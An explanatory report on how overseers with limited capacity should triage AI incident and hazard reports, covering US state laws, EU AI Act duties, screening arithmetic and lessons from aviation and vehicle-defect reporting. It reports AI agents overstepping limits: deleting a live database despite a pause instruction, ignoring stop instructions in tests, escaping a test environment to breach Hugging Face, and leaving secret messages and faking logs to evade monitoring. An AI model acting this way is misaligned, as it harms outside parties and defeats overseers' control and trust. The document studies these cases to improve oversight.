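# How AI incident and hazard reports should be triaged by overseers with limited capacity

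## What AI incident and hazard reports are, and who has to read them

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident report describes harm that an AI system caused or helped to cause. A hazard report describes a dangerous condition or behaviour that has not yet caused harm. Reports come from companies that build AI systems, their employees and customers, outside researchers and members of the public. They go to an overseer, a body that can act on them, such as a government regulator or a safety team inside an AI laboratory.

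Overseers collect reports because testing before release does not find everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces later failures to behaviour that emerges only in use, deliberate attacks and uses that nobody anticipated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised California's governor in June 2025 that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It also said that existing regulators might be able to deal with some of the problems that reports uncovered, without new powers specific to AI. Regulators can do this only if somebody reads the reports and has time to look into them.

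### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. In July 2025, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) deleted a company's live business database on an online coding platform, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) uses the case as an example of how AI errors now reach working systems.

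A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if chance or a safeguard had not prevented it. After the deletion, the platform separated its customers' development databases from their live ones. If an agent issued the same command today and wiped only the development copy, the company would lose nothing of value but would have a near miss to report. That report would contain nearly all the useful information that the original accident provided.

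A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Qiao and colleagues describe tests in simulated operating systems and databases in which some models exceeded their permissions or failed to obey a human instruction to stop. The tests damaged no real systems, but a model that ignores a stop instruction in a simulation may also ignore one in a hospital's scheduling system.

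People who keep records of such events disagree about which ones count as incidents, as a comparison of definitions by Sidhu and colleagues shows. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" alongside alleged harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident as something that has led to harm, so the wiped development copy would count as an incident for the database but not for the OECD. The definitions also leave open how to count a failure that recurs, or one that spreads across many copies of a model. In the best-known case of 2026, models belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by legal researchers at LawAI, puts the number of agents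 involved at roughly 1,200, of which 700 took part in the attack. Most people would call that one incident, but an automated monitor that raises an alert for each agent would produce hundreds of alerts.

Triage means deciding which reports get attention, how much, and in what order. Escalation means passing a report to someone with more authority or expertise, because a rule requires it or the reader judges it wise. An analyst at a laboratory might find the three examples above in one morning's queue. She might close the near miss after checking that the separation of databases held, send the report of the deleted database to the product team, and escalate the ignored stop instruction to whoever can cut off the model's access to tools. A colleague could reasonably put the deleted database first, because that harm has already happened and a customer is waiting. Triage methods are largely meant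 to settle such disagreements in advance.

### Who receives reports

So far, mostly state agencies receive AI incident and hazard reports in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most capable AI models that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's law, SB 53, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Cal OES web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents". Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

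The page gives no figure for staff, budget or reports received. The public will learn little more from other sources, because the law provides only for a yearly aggregate. LawAI adds that nothing in the law lets Cal OES demand a follow-up report. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must also restrict reports about internal use to personnel with a specific need to know. This protects commercial and security secrets but leaves fewer people to read the reports. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of the co-authors has since moved to Cal OES.

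New York's reports go to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois's go to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and its Attorney General. KPMG, the accountancy firm, notes that the agency must set up a reporting channel for the public as well as for developers. None of these bodies began as an AI regulator. An emergency agency is used to handling urgent messages and staffing duty desks around the clock, but it will have to hire or borrow people who can judge whether a developer's account of a model's behaviour makes sense.

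The European Union divides the work, and its AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports of serious incidents from the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to demand access to those models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff, though not all of them necessarily read incident reports. The office must also handle reports from three other channels, which Gao (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese account of the start of enforcement: a complaints tool for the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

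The office also depends on what companies choose to tell it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to it, but did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI attributes the omission at least partly to uncertainty about what the law covers. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned even of the reported breach from a company blog post. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

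National authorities in the EU's member states are to oversee most other AI systems, including high-risk ones such as those embedded in regulated products, but they are further behind. Only eight of the 27 governments had notified the Commission of a single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to the parliamentary briefing that Gao cites. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so most reports about these systems will probably arrive later too. Reporting arrangements are even less developed elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

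Public databases collect reports but cannot order anyone to act. Volunteers and researchers can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, which uses a leaderboard to encourage contributions, and to the similar AIAAIC Repository. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage instead. Regulators can read all three, and publication puts some pressure on companies, but submitting an incident does not oblige any official to open a case.

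Inside the laboratories, by contrast, most reports come from machines. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers of monitoring. Fast automated filters check what users type and what models produce in real time; slower, more thorough classifiers examine whatever the filters flag; and other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast filters cannot detect. People then have to validate each alert and assign it a severity, and this work grows whenever the monitors are made more sensitive. Written reports are still needed as well. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

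### How many reports there are

The most useful public series comes from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Qiao and colleagues report that it has about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for January to August 2026. That is roughly 225 a month in 2024, 380 in 2025 and at least 575 in 2026. Older figures attributed to the monitor, about 20 incidents a month in 2018 and a peak of 844 in early 2024, fit badly with this series, because 844 in one month would be nearly a third of the newer total for 2024. A change in how the monitor gathers or groups articles might explain the gap. The older figures are best treated as historical and not combined with the newer ones.

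The monitor counts events reported in the press, not filings with a regulator. Its software collects and classifies news stories and groups those about the same event. Qiao and colleagues warn that media coverage and changes of method both affect the totals, so growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents. The series can also overstate or understate an overseer's workload. Most events in the news will never produce a filing where the law sets a high threshold, but one widely publicised failure may bring hundreds of accounts to a portal that is open to the public. The press also cannot cover what happens inside a laboratory until somebody discloses it.

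Regulators are nonetheless likely to receive more reports, because governments want more reporting. On 18 November, the Governor of California referred in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The accompanying recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. LawAI has urged California to require reports of near misses as well.

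### Why most warnings can be lost even with a good screen

Receiving more reports does not automatically help an overseer find more dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 reports arrive in a year and 10 of them point to a real and severe danger. The base rate, meaning the share of all reports that point to such a danger, is then one in a thousand. A first screen, done by a person or a program, passes 90% of these real warnings but also 5% of the other reports. Investigators therefore receive 9 real warnings and about 500 other reports, so roughly 1 in 57 of the reports they receive is a real warning.

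The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real warnings that the screen catches and *f* for the share of other reports that it lets through, is:

share of passed reports that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the result is about 0.018. An overseer that can investigate 100 of the 509 and picks them at random should expect to reach 1.8 real warnings. The screen discarded one of the ten real warnings, and about seven more would remain in the backlog.

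Each of those eight is a missed warning, meaning a report of a real and serious danger that the overseer closed, ignored or left too long. The 500 harmless reports that got through are false alarms, which took up the overseer's attention. Making the screen stricter reduces false alarms but increases missed warnings, and making it looser does the opposite. The table adds two such screens, again with invented rates, and the case of no screen.

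| Screen | Real warnings passed | False alarms passed | Passed reports that are real | Real warnings reached with 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,990 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Loose: catches 100%, passes 20% of the rest | 10 | 1,998 | 1 in 201 | 0.5 |
| As above: catches 90%, passes 5% of the rest | 9 | 500 | 1 in 57 | 1.8 |
| Strict: catches 60%, passes 0.5% of the rest | 6 | 50 | 1 in 9 | 6 |

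The strict screen rejects more real warnings than any other, yet it leads investigators to the most real warnings, because they can investigate everything it passes and still have capacity for 44 more investigations. The loose screen passes every real warning, but it also passes so many false alarms that investigators reach very few of the real ones. However, the four warnings that the strict screen rejects are closed files, and nobody will know they existed unless someone rechecks a sample of the discards, whereas a warning in the loose screen's backlog can still be found.

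The same arithmetic suggests which improvements would help most. Raising the original screen's detection rate from 90% to 100% lifts the expected catch from 1.8 to about 2. Doubling the number of investigations to 200 lifts it to 3.5. Cutting the share of harmless reports that get through from 5% to 1%, with detection still at 90%, lifts it to 8.3. This last change helps most because real warnings are so rare that false alarms take up most of the investigations. These figures assume that the overseer chooses at random which of the flagged reports to investigate, and an overseer that can rank them with any skill will do better.

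Wider reporting duties can make matters worse if capacity stays the same. Suppose a new rule on near misses doubles the inflow to 20,000 reports and raises the number of real warnings from ten to twelve. With the original screen, 100 random investigations would reach about 1.1 of the twelve, down from 1.8 of the ten. Near misses may still be worth collecting, since a cluster of them can reveal a danger that no single report would, but someone has to look at them together to see it.

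### The stages a report passes through

The order varies between overseers, and some skip a step, but a report that ends in action typically passes through these stages:

1. A developer, employee or member of the public decides that an event meets the rule for reporting and files an account of it.
2. A person or a program gives the report its first reading, after which the overseer closes or sets aside most of what has come in.
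3. Staff score the reports that remain, usually by how severe and how urgent they seem, and choose which to work on.
4. Analysts screen the whole collection statistically for a signal, a pattern that suggests a new or growing danger and deserves investigation without proving it.
5. Investigators verify the claims against evidence from independent sources, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission failed to do with the complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.
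6. Whoever holds the file escalates it to someone with the authority or expertise that the case needs.
7. That person decides whether to stop the dangerous activity, restrict it or let it continue.

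## Which events must be reported, and what a report should contain

A reporting threshold is the first step in triage, because it excludes events before any official reads about them. The company whose system caused the event usually applies the threshold. An overseer can recheck a sample of the reports it rejected, but it will learn of an event that the company wrongly failed to report only if a victim or some other outsider makes it public.

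### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws place the duty to report on frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

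A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
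- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only one of these that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm. The Illinois text sets a very high bar for a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Because the damage must come from a single incident, ten separate cyberattacks that cost $200 million each would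 not meet the test, even though they total $2 billion.

The states differ more on timing. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also uses 72 hours and reasonable belief. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), so a developer there can investigate for weeks before the 15 days begin. Under the reasonable-belief rule, overseers will receive reports earlier, but more of them will turn out to be wrong.

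All three states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a police force or another public safety agency rather than the office that collects the other reports, so the most urgent warning may reach a duty officer who has never dealt with an AI model.

The laws also partly determine the order in which reports are read. In each state the responsible office "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" reports from the public. Hugging Face is not known to build any model above the 10²⁶ threshold, so the office would probably not be required to review a report from it about an attack on its own servers.

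### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and systems. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

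Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for anything else. Because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, Article 73 will probably apply to few or no systems before December 2027.

The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is much lower than California's, because one seriously injured person is enough. It still requires actual harm, so near misses are excluded.

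| Rule | Event that triggers it | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Starts 1 January 2027 |
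| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that has systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Largely waits for the postponed high-risk rules |

### How the thresholds handled the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face is the best available test of these rules, because it was serious and two of the regimes were already in force. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Much of this happened over 13 hours. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

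California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the definition supports Snow. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control apply only when someone is killed or injured, and nobody is known to have been. The catastrophic-risk clause covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, as this one was, but nothing suggests that it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

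The deception clause is harder to dismiss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test at the time, so its lawyers could invoke the exception for evaluations. A critic could answer that OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not to have the agents deceive OpenAI. The clause also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is largely a matter of judgement, and a developer judging its own model has an incentive to decide that it need not report.

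The EU received a report, but the law may not have required one. The Next Web explains that Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had never released. Whether stolen code and compromised servers amount to "serious harm to property" is also unclear. Companies that are unsure of their duty can choose whether to report, and OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident in May.

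California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, but for most events it requires injury or enormous damage. The European law covers much smaller harms, but its duties begin only when a model reaches the market. If an unreleased model breaks into another company and injures nobody, its developer may not have to report it under either law. The new laws in New York and Illinois will not change this, because they use California's definition. They set a shorter deadline for reports, but OpenAI would still not have had to make one.

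### The case for wider reporting

Supporters of wider reporting argue that overseers are missing the events they most need to study. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research organisation, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies the agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief recommends that these laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, including near misses.

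The Hugging Face case supports the proposal to require reports of near misses. In late May, weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen models reach the open internet from their test environment, and the requirement would have covered that escape. A report might not have prevented the attack, though, because somebody at the receiving office would have had to recognise its importance and persuade OpenAI to change or stop the test.

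The existing laws also don't allow for adding small events together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU rules by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither regime had a way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, required near misses to be reported, or let a case be escalated because the harm would be irreversible. If 40 companies each lose a little money to the same fault in a model, each loss may fall below the threshold, and no official will see that they share a cause.

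SB 53's purpose is broader than its reporting threshold. Lawmakers wrote in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that timely reports are essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An emerging risk will rarely have killed anyone yet. The state's November recommendations would expand incident reporting, but they are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

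### Workload and defensive reporting

The main objection to a wider reporting rule is that overseers could not read all the reports it would bring in. Cal OES defended the current threshold to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 is not meant to capture every security breach at an AI company. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that a wider duty may increase the burden on both companies and authorities, particularly if people must review each report by hand.

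Evaluations alone could generate many near misses. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. A laboratory that runs thousands of evaluations a year might have more to report than a small office could read. Investigators may then reach fewer real dangers than before, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

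High fines for failing to report can make reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how banks report transactions that may involve money laundering. A bank monitors its customers and privately estimates how suspicious each transaction is. The government uses the bank's reports to choose what to investigate, and fines the bank if it later finds laundering that the bank didn't report. If fines are too low, the bank has little reason to monitor or report. As fines rise, it reports transactions it considers less and less suspicious. If fines are high enough, it reports everything, and the reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate.

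A simplified version of the bank's choice shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is laundering, *q* the chance that the government would later discover it, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by filing whenever

*p* × *q* × *F* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*qF*)

A bank will report weaker suspicions as the fine for failing to report rises. It has no reason to consider how much of investigators' time its weak reports waste, because it doesn't bear that loss.

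Takáts found that the model fitted what happened in the United States. Fines rose, especially after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and banks filed many more reports, yet prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of national trends, and prosecutors' priorities also changed after 2001, which could explain part of the fall.

The same inequality applies to AI developers, with *p* as the probability that an event legally qualifies. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. If filing costs $2,000 in staff time and the state would discover one in five unreported incidents, a developer facing the $1 million fine should report any event with more than a 1% chance of qualifying. For the $3 million fine, the threshold is about 0.3%. Software that drafts reports would lower the filing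 cost and therefore the threshold.

But a report could cost a developer far more than staff time if it leads to an investigation, a lawsuit or a delayed product. If the expected cost of reporting is $500,000, the $1 million fine gives the developer no financial reason to report even an event that certainly qualifies. With the $3 million fine, the developer would have a financial reason to report only events that were more than 83% likely to qualify. These figures are invented, but they suggest that defensive over-reporting is a danger mainly where filing is cheap and harmless to the developer.

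So far, the evidence on AI suggests under-reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state laws make reporting somewhat less risky by exempting the reports from public-records requests. Over-reporting could become a problem later, particularly if lawmakers combine a vague duty to report near misses with large fines.

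### Tiered duties and short forms

A single reporting threshold produces either too many reports or too few. Lawmakers could use several tiers, with a full and rapid report for serious harm, a short form for near misses and a voluntary channel for everything else. Wei and Heim (2025) count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They draw on case studies of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and consider mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together.

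The tiers reduce the overseer's workload only if it handles each one differently. Investigators could take individual cases from the top tier, while an analyst reads near misses in batches and looks for repeated faults. Large developers could attach a list of near misses to their quarterly risk summaries for Cal OES, with one line per event and consistent codes for models and types of failure. An analyst could then add up events that mean little individually, which the present rules do not provide for.

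Quarterly batches are too slow for some events. An escape in late May might not have been reported until after the July attack. A tiered rule therefore needs a short list of near misses that developers must report immediately, and an agent's escape from a test environment is an obvious candidate. Lawmakers could define these events by what the system did, so that developers don't have to estimate catastrophic risk. "An agent reached the internet from an environment meant to block it" is much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

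Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee makes sense for banks that file too many reports, but charging AI developers that already avoid reporting would be a mistake. Large fines could apply to concealing serious harm, with little or no penalty for an honest misjudgement about a near miss. In Illinois, each large developer must from January pay its share of the cost of administering the law, however many reports it files. This charge could pay for more people to read reports without discouraging developers from filing them, although it would not stop a developer from filing too many.

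### What makes a report usable

A developer's report could comply with SB 53 and still not give the reader enough information to decide what to do. The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items. Illinois's reporting mechanism includes all four, but its list of what a developer must disclose omits internal use.

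Imagine a report that reads: "On 3 March a model altered its activity logs to hide its actions from our monitoring system. This qualifies as deception that increased catastrophic risk. The incident involved internal use." That covers every required item. The duty officer still does not know which model it was, whether it is still running or whom to telephone. For triage, a first report also needs:

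- The model's name and version. These let the reader connect the report with others about the same model and find out who else uses it.
- The evidence, or at least where it is and how long the company will keep it. This should include who or what produced the logs, because the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified some of theirs. GovAI also wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve.
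- Whether the danger continues. The company may have shut the model down, removed some of its permissions or done nothing yet.
- The possible reach, meaning how many people, copies of the model or connected systems the same failure could affect. For a near miss, this matters more than the harm so far, which is zero.
- A named contact who understands the incident and can answer questions the same day.

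Longer frameworks cover some of this, but their designers also had other purposes. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues compared it with forms from the European Commission and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then wrote their own template.

| Subject | SB 53 | OECD framework | 2026 template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
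| Time | Date of the incident | Timeline of the incident | Start, detection and end dates, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| System | Only whether internal use was involved | Context of use, autonomy, and whether several AI systems interacted | Model name, version and intended use; optional details of autonomy and connected tools |
| Harm | No separate item | Types and severity of harm, and groups affected, such as children or businesses | Types of harm and who suffered it; optional numbers of people and economic damage |
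| Cause | No separate item | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Suspected contributing factors |

The 2026 template is the most useful of these for a first reading, mainly because it requires the model's version and lets the reporter admit uncertainty. It also asks for observable behaviour separately from suspected causes, so a company's early theory is less likely to affect its account of the facts. But the form for initial and follow-up reports has weaknesses for triage. It makes contact details optional but requires the reporter's name, which would deter an employee who wanted to remain anonymous. It has no separate field for evidence. It defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal, so a reader must infer from an end date of "unknown" that the danger may be continuing. Its questions about numbers cover only people the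 incident has already affected, not how far the same failure could spread.

A form with every useful field would take too long to complete in an emergency. Sidhu and colleagues recommend staged reports, with technical detail and a full causal analysis left for later. Under the European Commission's template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive root cause. Staged reporting suits a 72-hour deadline, since a developer may know within an hour that an agent has escaped but need weeks to explain how. The American state laws allow, but do not require, a developer to amend its first report.

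Cal OES may be able to improve its form without new legislation. SB 53 requires a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, which suggests they are a minimum, so the office could probably add the other questions as optional ones. Illinois has partly solved the problem of contacts. From January, each large developer must file the names and details of three people, in order of priority, and the first is responsible for answering the state's inquiries.

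## The first human reading, and checks on what it discards

A good reporting form helps only if the person who first reads the report recognises what it describes. Two American agencies have relied on such readers for decades. NASA collects safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers, and received about 408 per working day in 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, collects complaints about defects from the public, and received about 330 per working day in 2014. The agencies organised the reading very differently, despite their similar workloads.

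### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It asked NASA to run the system because NASA does not investigate or punish pilots.

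ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023 and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle them:

1. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They give it a broad category, decide how much more work it needs and look for hazards that call for a warning.
2. Staff combine reports about the same event into one record.
3. Analysts choose some reports for full analysis and code them with a standard set of terms. They may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
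4. Staff remove names and other identifying details.
5. After a final check of the coding, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

NASA's 2026 account mentions only one analyst per report, so the agency may have simplified either the description or the procedure. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, with more than 600 years of combined aviation experience. The briefing does not give the number of analysts or the share of reports they analyse fully, so the cost of a similar service is hard to estimate.

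The telephone calls are possible because reporters give their names at first. NASA later returns the strip of the form that carries the name, and the reporter keeps it as proof of filing. An anonymous form would protect reporters more simply, but an analyst who didn't understand one would have nobody to ask. Even with NASA's method, nobody can go back to the reporter with a new question once staff have destroyed the original.

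The proof of filing matters because the FAA offers reporters limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have no other violation in the previous five years. The offer excludes crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to report their own mistakes, including trivial ones they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

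ASRS cannot order anyone to fix anything. When analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to the FAA, an airport or another body with authority, and they discuss some alerts with the FAA in a monthly call. They sent about 1,560 alerts from 2014 to 2023, or roughly one for every 600 reports. Some led directly to fixes. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to repaint an X, enlarge it and move it closer to the runway edge, although the area already met the standards. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed pilots a different holding pattern from the one on controllers' charts.

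These cases show that ASRS finds real hazards and that other organisations act on some of them. They do not show how common any hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation reference article, warns that people often treat ASRS reports as a statistically valid dataset when they are not. For example, reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that drop does not show that each flight became safer. NASA also cannot prove that ASRS has reduced accidents, and calls the number prevented "unknowable".

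### The close calls near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. From February 2020 to October 2024, pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through a single industry programme. ASRS and other databases held more, according to Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the board's full analysis.

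The FAA also had software that automatically flagged risky encounters. It produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. They did not normally check pilots' voluntary reports, and an FAA safety manager acknowledged that reviewers disagreed about which encounters could have become collisions. A reviewer looking for violations will close a report if two aircraft nearly hit each other but everybody followed the rules. An official who reads AI reports only to decide whether they meet the legal definition of a "critical safety incident" could make the same mistake.

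Part of the difficulty was that nobody had defined "too close". By one measure, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. By a stricter measure, helicopters on the two main routes came within 500 feet of an airplane 5.6 times a month. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* gives a figure of more than 15,000 "near misses", which matches the broader measure over 39 months. Even the stricter count should have worried anyone who looked at it, but the FAA did not use the radar data behind these counts to track close encounters before the crash.

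Better first readers would have helped, but they could not have moved the helicopter route, and some people at the airport already understood the danger. After a helicopter and a jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing the route. They later asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on pilots' charts, and it refused because its charting rules reserved "hotspots" for movements on the ground. An NTSB investigator told the board that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The NTSB's probable cause for the accident included the FAA's failures to evaluate its data and act on recommendations.

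### NHTSA's complaints and the General Motors ignition switch

In several small General Motors (GM) models, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position when the driver's knee touched the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. Its compensation fund approved claims for more than 110 deaths. NHTSA had been receiving complaints about the problem since 2003.

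The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), its internal watchdog, examined how NHTSA had missed the defect. When DOT OIG published *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), one NHTSA employee read every incoming complaint, nearly 78,000 in 2014, and spent about half of each day on other duties. If that left four hours for reading, he had about 44 seconds per complaint. He sent roughly 10% to eight "advanced screeners" for a closer look and set the other 90% aside, with no assurance that anyone would read them again.

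NHTSA had given him no formal guidance. He relied on experience and a few informal rules, such as passing on most complaints about seat belts or air bags that failed to deploy. He gave engine problems lower priority. That was reasonable for most engine complaints but unfortunate for this defect, which many drivers experienced as a stalled engine. His division chief called supervision of his work "minimal". The advanced screeners had little more help, and the three who handled air bags had no training in them.

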